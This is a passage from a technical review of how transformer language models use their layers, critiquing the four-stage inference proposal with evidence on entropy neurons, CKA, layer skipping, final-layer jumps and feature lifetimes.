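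Lad and colleagues illustrate the idea with the suffix "-ing". They ranked neurons by how differently each neuron's output vector affects tokens with and without this ending. They then trained a linear probe to predict the ending from the activations of 32 such neurons in GPT-2 XL.

A probe like this should become more accurate as it combines more neurons. Suppose each neuron's activation is +1 when the next token ends in "-ing" and −1 when it doesn't, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. One neuron is right 69% of the time. The average of 32 is right 99.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 76% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The gain from combining neurons therefore depends mostly on how correlated their errors are, which the experimenter can measure directly.

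An increase in accuracy isn't specific to ensembles, though. A probe would also benefit from combining neurons that handle different cases, for example if one responded after "is", another after "without" and a third after "keep". The probe also can't show whether the prediction depends on many of these neurons or a few.

Removing neurons one at a time and together would come closer to answering the question. Suppose the 32 neurons together add 3.2 to the logit of the correct "-ing" token.

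| Arrangement | Remove one neuron | Remove all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | each "-ing" token loses about 0.1 | each loses about 3.2 |
| Division of labour | one "-ing" token in 32 loses 3.2, the others nothing | each loses about 3.2 |
| Backups | almost no loss, because other neurons increase their output | each loses about 3.2 |

In the first two rows, removing one neuron has an average effect of 0.1, so the experimenter also has to look at the spread across tokens. Logits are also a better measure here than top-1 agreement. If the correct token leads by 1.0, removing any single neuron from the ensemble leaves it in first place, while removing eleven pushes it into second. The individual effects have added up, but top-1 agreement makes this look like redundancy that suddenly runs out.

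Lad and colleagues report no such comparison for their prediction neurons. They infer an ensemble mainly from the mild damage caused by deleting layers, but deleting layers in the feature-engineering region also does little damage.

The closest experiment is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which tests small groups of neurons, including nine for the plural "-s", nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying from earlier text. For each group, the researchers kept every subset in turn (up to 512) and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction on 100 prompts. This is the right kind of comparison, but the neurons weren't selected as prediction or suppression neurons, and the plural group lies entirely in the first seven layers. The intervention also keeps only the chosen group and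 a set of always-active neurons, so the rest of the model can't respond as it would after an ordinary deletion.

Other work shows that late predictions can depend on many neurons or on very few. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that a model could solve 80% of addition prompts using about 1% of its neurons, with the rest fixed at their averages. Roughly 700 neurons within that 1% were needed to account for 80% of the direct effect on the answer, and most of the strongest were in later layers. The number of neurons alone doesn't show that they form an ensemble, because each could supply a different part of a sum. Removing some of them increased the correct answer's average lead but reduced accuracy, so their contributions weren't interchangeable votes for the same answer.

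*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) shows that a model can convert an internal result into a prediction without an ensemble. The model solves number puzzles, and the researchers chose 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. They replaced the activation of the final-layer neuron or neurons for one cell with its average. The correct digit's logit for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66. The middle layers had already ranked the correct digit first, but the prediction depended on those specific neurons. Dedicated neurons may be more practical in a puzzle model because it has far fewer possible outputs than a language model.

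### What the last layers suppress

The first evidence for the fourth stage is the sharp rise in suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that these neurons remove obsolete features, make improbable tokens less likely and adjust the model's confidence. However, the year neurons are most active when the next token is a year, so they often suppress a likely token. McGrath and colleagues found the same tendency in whole MLP sublayers.

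Lowering the logit of the most likely token usually makes a distribution flatter. The earlier probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fish" have an entropy of 1.30 bits. Subtracting 0.5 from the logit of "cat" changes them to 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13, and the entropy rises to 1.42 bits. A large number of suppression neurons is therefore compatible with a final stage that either sharpens predictions or flattens them. Such flattening could help explain why entropy rose in the last layers of some Pythia models.

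The second piece of evidence is the norm of the MLP outputs, which grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all sixteen models. This is weak evidence of sharpening by itself, because the residual stream grows too. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B added less relative to the residual stream. A vector with a large norm can also have almost no direct effect on any logit, as with some neurons in the last layer.

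The third is an experiment in which Lad and colleagues took blocks of five consecutive layers and ran each layer twice before moving to the next, as in 4-5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9-10. Repeating blocks in the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction below that of the intact model, and lowered it more than repeating earlier blocks did. They interpret this as extra sharpening, and add that repeats at 80–90% of depth improved benchmark scores.

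### Lower entropy without removing anything

Lower entropy doesn't show that a model has removed a feature. Multiplying every logit by the same number $\beta$ greater than 1 also lowers entropy, and it leaves the tokens in the same order. If $z$ stands for the logits and $H$ for the entropy in nats,

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance uses the model's own probabilities at that value of $\beta$. The derivative is negative unless all the tokens with any probability have equal logits. Users of language models make the same change when they lower the sampling temperature.

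In the three-word example, scaling and suppression can produce the same entropy:

| | cat | dog | fish | Entropy | Odds of cat to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits | 2.0 |
| All logits multiplied by 1.85 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.92 bits | 3.6 |
| "fish" suppressed completely | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.92 bits | 2.0 |

Suppressing "fish" leaves the odds between the other two words unchanged, but scaling raises them. To distinguish the two in the repeat experiment, a researcher could plot each token's logit in the altered model against its logit in the intact one. Scaling would put the points on a straight line with a slope above 1. Suppression would leave most points on the line where the two logits are equal and put a few well below it. The plot should leave out extremely unlikely tokens, which could dominate the fit without affecting the prediction.

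The improved benchmark scores are also inconclusive. The example in the appendix is HellaSwag, which compares the total probabilities of several multi-word endings, and scaling the logits can change which ending scores highest. A better check would be the share of positions where the top-ranked token is correct, because scaling alone can't change it.

### Neurons that control confidence

Language models contain neurons that do almost nothing except scale the logits. Gurnee and colleagues found one, which they called an entropy neuron, in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model. Its weights were unusually large, but its output vector had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model, and a uniform change doesn't affect the softmax. When they increased its activation, the correct token's rank hardly changed, but the entropy rose sharply.

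Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons operate. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small takes vectors with 768 numbers, but about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. This increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

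Suppose the part of the stream that the output map can read has length 4, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 in a direction that the map can't read. The total length becomes $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$. The readable part is unchanged before normalization, but afterward it is only 80% as large as it would have been without the neuron, and so is every logit.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss once with the normalization's divisor allowed to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the results differed substantially, and in some cases fixing the divisor removed most of the effect. The study found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, including models from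 three of the families used for the four-stage proposal.

They also found a second kind, token-frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If $f_v$ is the frequency of token $v$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change,

$$p'_v \propto p_v\, f_v^{\,\alpha}$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the prediction towards overall token frequencies, which models tend to predict when the context is uninformative, and a negative $\alpha$ moves it away from them. Unlike pure scaling, this can change which token ranks first. The change depends on how common a token is, not on what the text is about, so it still doesn't amount to removing an obsolete feature.

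These neurons show that confidence and content can change separately in the last layer, but they don't fully explain the repeat experiment. Entropy neurons mostly reduce confidence. When text repeats itself, for example, they make the model less certain that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't. Running them twice should raise entropy, but repeating late layers lowered it. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy. A repeated layer could also lower entropy by adding its evidence for the leading tokens a second time. Holding the final divisor at its normal value during the repeat would show how much of the drop in entropy comes through the normalization.

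*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) helps show how much depends on these neurons. It describes versions of GPT-2 that work without normalization. In the altered GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons were the same as in the original, but removing them no longer affected the loss, which confirms that they act through normalization. The altered model was also less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. The size of this change is unclear because the paper gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy as 0.0019 before and 0.034 after, but prints an interval of 0.018 to 0.020 beside the first figure. If the true value is 0.019, the gap less than doubled instead of growing eighteenfold.

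*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants and changes how confident they are. The ten clearest entropy neurons in the last layer were largely the same in both versions and had similar weights. The researchers conclude that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. The comparison doesn't establish this, because neurons with identical weights can still have different activations if earlier layers have changed. Measuring the neurons' activations in both versions on the same prompts would settle the question.

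All this is another reason to prefer the fourth stage's later name, residual calibration. Suppression neurons, entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons all adjust the final distribution, and some of them do it by making the model less certain. The claim that the last layers eliminate obsolete features needs separate evidence, because a token's logit can fall while the feature that supported it stays in the residual stream.

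### Whether the last layer has to change so much

The last layer stands out in another measurement. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the residual stream:

$$\Psi_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)\big)$$

This is half of the Block Influence score that Men and colleagues use for pruning. In most of the eight open models they tested, the middle layers turned the stream only slightly and the last layer turned it much more. They call this difference a jump and measure it as the increase in $\Psi$ from the second-last layer to the last, multiplied by 100. The jumps ranged from 0.48 to 22.2. In the model with the lowest value, most of the increase came one layer earlier.

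The jump isn't present from the start of training. It grew throughout in all four models with public checkpoints:

| Share of training completed | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.0 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 6.1 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 4.9 | 7.6 | 10.3 |

The size of the jump also depends on how the developer trains the model. Shibata and colleagues trained two models with 170 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The jump was 1.9 in the model trained in 20,000 large steps and 7.2 in the one trained in 200,000 small steps.

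They then tried to prevent it by adding a penalty to the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\,\Psi_\ell$$

The weights $w_\ell$ increase with depth, so the penalty for turning the residual stream is larger in later layers. Penalizing only the last layer would just have moved the jump to the layer before it. The table shows the results at the setting used for all three model sizes. The average covers nine benchmarks, including LAMBADA.

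| Model | Jump | Average score | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170M | 7.2 → 0 | 47.5 → 48.5 | 32.0 → 31.7 |
| 1B | 5.4 → 0 | 55.8 → 56.2 | 46.6 → 47.2 |
| 3.4B | 5.2 → 0 | 60.2 → 60.8 | 55.9 → 57.2 |

In the 3.4B model, the last layer's $\Psi$ fell from 0.076 to 0.002, which means it turned the stream by about 5 degrees instead of 32. Most layers before the last few turned the stream slightly more than in the ordinary model. The average scores rose a little, so a sharp turn at the end isn't necessary for good performance on these tests. The results were less consistent on LAMBADA, which is the most relevant test of the fourth stage because it requires an exact prediction. The two larger models improved at this setting, but the 170M model did slightly worse at five of the six settings tested.

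Models may still need a final calibration. A small turn can change the logits considerably if the output map is sensitive to its direction. The penalty may also have moved the same work into earlier layers. Task accuracy doesn't show how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Also, all the models trained with the penalty are Llama-type models.

The study also includes LayerSkip, a Llama model with extra training that makes its middle layers predict the next token through the model's own output map. A readable prediction can therefore form before the late layers. LayerSkip still has a jump at the end, so a late conversion into output form can't be the only cause of the jump.

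The models trained with the penalty would be a good way to test the fourth stage. A researcher could count their suppression neurons, compare their calibration with the ordinary models' calibration, and delete the last layer from both. If suppression neurons still dominated the last layers and deleting the last layer still did severe damage, the stage would not depend on the jump. If the suppression neurons had spread to earlier layers and deleting the last layer did no more damage than deleting one of its neighbours, the separate final stage would be a product of ordinary training.

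## Deciding how many stages there are and where they begin

If a model works in stages, something measurable should change where one stage ends and the next begins. Researchers look for a jump in the damage from deleting layers, for blocks in a table comparing every pair of layers, or for a turning point in a curve such as the logit lens's KL divergence. Each method needs a rule for locating boundaries, such as a threshold for "catastrophic" damage or a definition of where a gradual decline starts. Lad and colleagues give no such rule for their four stages, so readers have to place the boundaries by eye.

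### Comparing layers with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and others proposed for comparing neural networks in 2019, measures whether two layers arrange the same texts in the same way. Run $n$ texts through the model and take one vector per text from each layer. Let these vectors be the rows of a matrix $X$ for one layer and $Y$ for the other, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version of CKA is

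$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Put another way, make a table for each layer of the dot products between every pair of texts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if one layer's vectors are a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

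Lad and colleagues applied CKA to the vectors at the last token of texts from the Pile, which were up to 512 tokens long and processed in batches of 128. They used a version that corrects for small samples. The correction matters because GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 entries, and with only 128 texts the ordinary formula gives high scores even to unrelated vectors. They found blocks of similar neighbouring layers in several models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. They interpret each block as a group of layers that share one kind of computation.

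A model without stages can also produce something like a block. Suppose every layer adds one new feature to the stream, all features are independent and equally strong, and no layer changes an earlier one. The CKA between layer $a$ and a later layer $b$ is then $\sqrt{a/b}$:

| Layers compared | 2 and 4 | 10 and 12 | 30 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Every layer does the same amount of computation, but late layers are far more similar to each other than early ones are. Grouping layers with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would leave layer 2 on its own and put layers 26 to 32 in one block. A sudden drop in similarity between two neighbouring layers is therefore better evidence of a stage boundary than a large block is.

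High CKA doesn't mean that layers can be swapped, either. If one layer rotated the whole stream, CKA between the streams before and after it would still be 1, but later layers would receive their inputs in directions they weren't trained on. Cosine similarity, which *Transformer Layers as Painters* uses, does respond to rotation. But unlike CKA, it doesn't subtract the mean, so it includes any component shared by all texts. Csordás and colleagues found cosine similarities often close to 1 between all neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which they attribute to a transformer's vectors tending to point in similar directions. Both measures compare whole streams, so they reveal little about single features.

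### Signs that change at different depths

The table lists some of the signs that Lad and colleagues associate with each boundary, with approximate depths for a 32-layer model.

| Proposed boundary | Sign | Where it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization to feature engineering | Deleting a layer is no longer catastrophic | after layer 1 |
| | Attention becomes less local | gradually, with no clear turning point |
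| Feature engineering to prediction ensembling | Word-sense probe passes its peak | around the middle |
| | Logit-lens divergence starts to fall | around the middle |
| | Prediction neurons start to appear | around the middle |
| Prediction ensembling to residual sharpening | Prediction neurons pass their peak | around layer 27 |
| | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | last few layers |
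| | Deleting a layer is very harmful again | layer 32 |

The three signs agree most in the middle of the model, but "around the middle" could refer to many layers, and two of the signs depend on the same unembedding matrix. They agree least on where detokenization ends. It ends after one layer according to the deletion curve, but words and nonwords were easiest to tell apart at layer 13 of Llama2-7B.

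The last two stages also share some signs. Lad and colleagues list a narrowing output distribution under both, so it can't be used to locate the boundary between them. They also describe prediction and suppression neurons as working together in the ensemble, and in their "-ing" experiment the most accurate single-neuron probes used suppression neurons. They propose a separate final stage because prediction neurons become less common in roughly the last 10% of layers, while the provisional prediction keeps approaching the final one, sometimes faster than before.

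Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the stage boundaries are approximate and that several stages may occur in the same layer. They also say that the stages describe average trends, which individual tokens may not follow, and that they did not isolate the causes of differences between models.

Averaging over tokens can change the apparent number of stages. Suppose half the tokens switch from one kind of processing to another at layer 10, and the other half at layer 20. The average curve then has three levels, although each token goes through only two stages. If the switches are spread evenly between layers 10 and 20, the average curve slopes smoothly between those layers, even though every token switches abruptly.

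### How depth varies between tokens

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found large differences of this kind. They used the tuned lens to read provisional predictions in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. For ordinary text, they gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. For facts, they used only the questions from the MQuAKE dataset that the model answered correctly. The table shows the average layer at which Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, first ranked its final choice of token at the top.

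| Predicted token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 |
| Answer consisting of one token | about 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | about 27 |
| Second token | about 20 |
| Third token | about 12 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the process as "guess-then-refine". After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. To check that the tuned lens wasn't biased toward common tokens, they retrained it with the most common token's influence on training reduced a thousandfold, and that token still dominated the early predictions.

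The final prediction can appear at an early layer before the model has finished its work on that token. For example, a lens that always gave "the" would be right from layer 1 wherever the final prediction is "the". If, as reported, 75% of first-layer choices are common tokens and a fifth of those remain the final prediction, they match it at about 15% of positions. Common tokens make up 33% of final predictions, so nearly half of those predictions may have ranked first since layer 1, largely by default.

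For the facts, Gupta and colleagues kept only correct predictions, so the averages come from 409 prompts for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. Comparing all three positions on the same questions would show how much of the difference between them remains.

For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found two phases. The permitted answers (A, B, C and D in MMLU) rise to the top of the provisional ranking in the first half of the model, and the ranking then changes mainly among those answers in the second half. To test this, they ran a sentiment question, whose permitted answers are "positive" and "negative", and copied its stream at the answer position into the same layer during an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they copied into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied into a late one.

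This change occurred at nearly the same depth as the first layer where the permitted answers filled the top ranks of the tuned lens. Agreement between two different methods makes the boundary more credible than a turning point in a single curve would be. The copying experiment shows when the set of possible answers is settled at that position. It doesn't show that the later layers reason about which answer is right, because a late copy would carry over the sentiment answer whether or not the model had already chosen it.

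### Two halves

Csordás and colleagues describe a single main boundary near the middle. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of their measurements used ten random GSM8K problems. They divided the norm of each layer's update by the norm of the residual stream it entered. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle (especially for attention), and rose again in the last few layers.

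The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. The cosine similarity between a layer's update and the stream was near zero at the start, then mostly positive for a while, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turned positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing features and a positive one as strengthening them. They note that new features would not show up in this measure if the layer writing them also erased old ones. More simply, some of the negative values could reflect control of the stream's length. An update that points exactly against the stream only shortens it, and the normalization before every later sublayer cancels the shortening. Such an update gives later updates more weight without erasing any particular feature.

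A third test separated a layer's effect on the next-token prediction from its effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a random position in the text and measured the changes at later positions. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect there, apart from a few near the very top. The second-half layers still matter to the prediction at the current position, though they hardly affect one another's updates. The researchers conclude that the late layers make separate adjustments to the current prediction and produce little that other layers or later tokens use.

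Part of this decline is unavoidable. A layer at one position can influence later positions only through attention in the layers after it, so the last layer can't influence them at all. But the effect nearly disappears around the middle, even though about 40 layers of attention remain. At the same depth, the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction begins to fall, and the overlap between their top five tokens begins to rise.

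This is closer agreement than the four-stage proposal offers for most of its boundaries. The pattern also appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and, less strongly, in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to collect information without building on one another's results from earlier positions. The model began to combine information across positions around layer 40 of 64, and most of this combining happened in a single layer.

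### Does a harder problem use more layers?

If models solved a problem step by step through their layers, problems with more steps should make more use of the later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later positions. They used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 MQuAKE questions for each number of facts that the model has to chain together. The score did not increase with difficulty or with the number of facts.

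The score is an average, so it can miss some changes. A problem that depends equally on layers 10 and 30 scores 20, the same as one that depends only on layer 20. But a second test gave a similar result. The researchers replaced the stream at one token with an average stream, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which the model no longer needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, the tokens of every step mattered until about the middle of the model, and later steps did not depend on deeper layers. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

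Gupta and colleagues, who also used MQuAKE, found that harder tokens need more layers. They measured when a particular token became readable, whereas the depth score measures which layers affect later positions, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict these results. A determiner can be readable at layer 5 even if the model uses its remaining layers the same way it does for a difficult noun.

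### Boundaries in models of different depth

Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models to find out what a deeper model does with its extra layers. One has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, and the other has 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For each of the 1,344 ways to pair a layer from one model with a layer from the other, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. The predictions were best for layers at about the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

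If this holds generally, a boundary at 50% of depth in one model should appear at about 50% in another. But the linear maps don't show that boundaries exist, because a gradual process stretched over more layers would produce the same match. Csordás and colleagues also tested only one pair of models. Some signs don't scale this way. The catastrophic damage from deleting the first layer stays at that layer, whether the model has 12 layers or 48.

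### Other ways to count

Researchers divided language models by depth before the four-stage proposal. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney and others used probes to find which layers of BERT hold the information needed for different language tasks. Parts of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, names, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The tasks overlapped across many layers, so they form an order rather than a set of separate stages. BERT doesn't predict the next token, so the pipeline has no direct equivalent of the last two stages.

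*Transformer Layers as Painters* proposes three representation spaces, for the beginning, middle and end of a model. But it describes "four or five" groups in the similarity matrix for Llama2-13B: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the final layer or two. The number depends on whether a single unusual layer counts as a group.

Csordás and colleagues make a similar choice when they divide the layers into two halves. They attribute the near-zero cosine similarity at the start to layers that gather context from neighbouring tokens, and treat the larger updates in the last few layers as an exception. Counting the layers at each end as separate regions would give four regions, roughly where Lad and colleagues place theirs.

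*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which examines Anthropic's Claude models, also reports three regions, but the first boundary is in a different place. The researchers built a "Jacobian lens" from the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final stream, at the same position and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

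Together with the output map, this matrix gives each vocabulary token a direction at layer $\ell$. When the stream points along that direction, the model tends to produce that token, now or later. The researchers used CKA to compare these directions between layers, instead of comparing the layers' vectors for a set of texts. They found an early block covering about the first third of the model, a long middle block from about L38 to L92 in their numbering, and a short final block. In the middle block, the lens shows abstract concepts that persist from one position to the next. In the final block, it mostly shows the next token.

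Several other measures changed at similar depths, but they came from the same lens, so the researchers tested the first boundary without it. They blended the input embeddings of two countries and put the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They varied the blend gradually from one country to the other, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In the early layers, the stream shifted smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

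This is evidence of a real change at the start of the middle band, at least for country names. The end of the band has no comparable test. The researchers warn that the transitions are more gradual in some models and showing only a subset of the layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are.

| Proposal | Main boundaries |
|---|---|
| *Transformer Layers as Painters* | after the first few layers; before the last one or two |
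| Lad and colleagues | in the early layers; around the middle; near the end |
| Csordás and colleagues | around the middle |
| *Verbalizable Representations* | about a third of the way through; shortly before the output |

All four sources find that the last few layers differ from the rest, and three also single out the first few. They disagree much more about the layers in between. Two report a change around the middle of the model, one reports a change about a third of the way through, and one finds that these layers share a single space.

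### Protein models

Lad and colleagues tested only models that predict the next token of a text. Protein language models are a harder test of whether the stages are universal. They read a protein as a sequence of amino acids, and their vocabulary has only about twenty tokens. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, studied 26 such models from seven families. They skipped layers at some positions in the sequence, measured the effect on later layers at other positions, and compared layers with linear CKA.

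Only two of the families predict tokens from left to right, so the researchers had to adapt the test for the rest. They masked 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at randomly chosen positions, and measured the effect at masked positions where they had not skipped it. They ran each model on 40 proteins.

In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on the layers that followed, and those late layers also had high CKA with one another. This pattern became clearer as ESM2 models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters, but it did not become clearer with size in ProGen3. In ESM3, which takes both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input, the weakest effects came mainly from skipping the earliest layers. Through the first 60% of its layers, its representations of sequence and structure were very similar, and its predictions of the effects of mutations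 barely improved. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form, and that most of the task-relevant computation happens later.

The five families that don't predict from left to right had two regions of weak effects, one early and one late. Siji and colleagues consider this consistent with the stages Lad and colleagues proposed. The result is evidence that these models use their layers unevenly, but not that they have the same four stages. An amino acid is already a complete token, so these models have no word pieces to join, and the study didn't count prediction or suppression neurons.

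Skipping and CKA could also agree because both depend on the size of a layer's update. If the update is small relative to the stream, the stream hardly changes, so CKA is close to 1 and skipping the layer usually does little. Removing an equally large part of the stream at every layer, as Tao and colleagues did for language models, would show whether the regions still differ when update size is no longer a factor.

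### What would make a stage more than a description

Any curve can be divided into four parts after the fact, and adding more parts never worsens the fit, which becomes perfect when every layer is its own stage. To show that four is the right number, a researcher would have to penalize extra boundaries or test the division on data not used to draw it. Either way, the rule for placing boundaries has to be precise and fixed in advance. For example, prediction ensembling could begin at the first layer where the logit-lens divergence falls 10% below its average over the first third of the model.

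Agreement between several signs is useful only if they could have disagreed. A 32-layer model has 31 places for a boundary. If each sign's boundary were placed at random, two signs would fall within two layers of each other about 16% of the time, and three would all fall that close together about 2% of the time. The signs also have to be independent. The tests with blended countries and copied answer positions, and the sweep of blocks by Westerhoff and colleagues, are good examples because each checked a boundary found with a lens by using a method that didn't rely on the lens.

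A stage theory should also predict results for models that weren't used to develop it. Lad and colleagues extended their study from eight models to sixteen, but they didn't state a depth and a margin of error for each boundary, so results from the new models could hardly have contradicted those boundaries. Their most testable claim is that prediction neurons peak at about 85% of depth. The two-halves account makes the clearer prediction that layers build on one another mainly in the first half, but Qwen 3 32B appears to be a counterexample.

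The most direct test of a stage boundary would use the interventions that first suggested the stages. If a 32-layer model changes from feature engineering to prediction ensembling after layer 16, reversing the order of layers 15 to 18 should do more damage than reversing layers 11 to 14 or 19 to 22, once the layers' updates are matched for size. Lad and colleagues report that swapping adjacent layers does no extra damage around the middle, but these swaps move each layer only one place. Reversing windows of four or more layers at every depth would show whether the proposed boundary matters to the model's predictions.

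## What the stages say about how long a feature lasts

The four stages describe when a model does each kind of work, while a feature's lifetime is the range of layers over which the result of that work persists. Detokenization may be over by layer 5, but the vector it produces for "Libertarian" could stay in the residual stream until the last layer. Lad and colleagues do suggest, however, that models construct features up to about the midpoint, then transform or compress them, and finally eliminate obsolete ones.

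Here, a feature's lifetime is how long it persists through the layers at one position in the text. This differs from persistence from one token to the next, which Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) study in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, and from persistence through training, which Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) study in *Features have life history. And we should care*.

### Four tests that can disagree

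Suppose layer 10 writes a feature into the stream at one token. A researcher could have any of four reasons for claiming that it lasts until layer 20:

| Test | What has to be true at layer 20 | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | the stream still extends in the direction that layer 10 wrote | project the stream onto that direction |
| Activity | the matching dictionary feature is still active on the same token | encode the stream with an SAE |
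| Decodability | a simple classifier can still read the property | train a linear probe at layer 20 |
| Use | removing the feature still changes the output | subtract it and compare predictions |

The tests can give different answers for the same feature:

| What happens after layer 10 | Direction | Activity | Decodability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature stays as written, but nothing later uses it | passes | passes | passes | fails |
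| Layer 15 moves it to a new direction | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| The rest of the stream grows until the SAE no longer registers the feature | passes | fails | usually passes | can pass |
| Layer 15 removes it, but the property still follows from other features | fails | fails | passes | fails |

A feature that moves passes the decodability test only if the researcher trains a new probe at each layer, and it passes the activity test only if the researcher has matched features by when they are active. The use test can also miss a feature, because removing one of two copies in the stream may change nothing even though the model uses both.

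Csordás and colleagues tested the use of whole updates instead of single features. They subtracted one layer's update from the input of a later layer of Llama 3.1 70B, without letting the change spread any further, and measured how much the later layer's own update changed. Layers that interacted strongly weren't necessarily close together, so some updates remain in use well after they enter the stream. The test doesn't identify which feature within the update the later layer used.

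### A vector that stays but shrinks

In an additive stream, a vector that a layer writes stays until a later update cancels it, but its share of the stream can shrink. If a feature's component has length 3 and the stream's norm grows from 30 to 120, the component's share falls from 10% to 2.5%. Each sublayer rescales its input, so later layers receive the feature at a quarter of its earlier strength. Keeping the share at 10% would require adding another 9 units in the same direction.

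Some dilution is normal, because the stream grows with depth even in an untrained model. Training could offset this with larger weights in later layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers use weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

This dilution can make a feature seem to disappear. If an SAE registers a feature only when its length exceeds 5% of the stream's norm, it stops registering the feature in the example once the norm passes 60, although no layer has removed it. An SAE that keeps only the 32 strongest features drops it as soon as 32 others are stronger. A layer would have to write a vector of length 3 in the opposite direction to remove the feature completely, and a researcher can look for that update.

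### What similar neighbours leave open

Much of the evidence for stages comes from comparing neighbouring layers, but even an exact count of the features two neighbours share would not determine how long features last. In a 32-layer model with 1,000 features in the residual stream at every layer, neighbouring layers would share 950 features if each layer replaced a random 5% of them, but also if 95% were permanent and the remaining 5% lasted for only one layer.

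| | Random 5% replaced | 95% permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared by neighbouring layers | 95% | 95% |
| Features shared by layers ten apart | about 60% | 95% |
| Distinct features in the whole model | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| Average lifetime | 12.5 layers | 12.5 layers |
| Features present at only one layer | about 7% | 63% |

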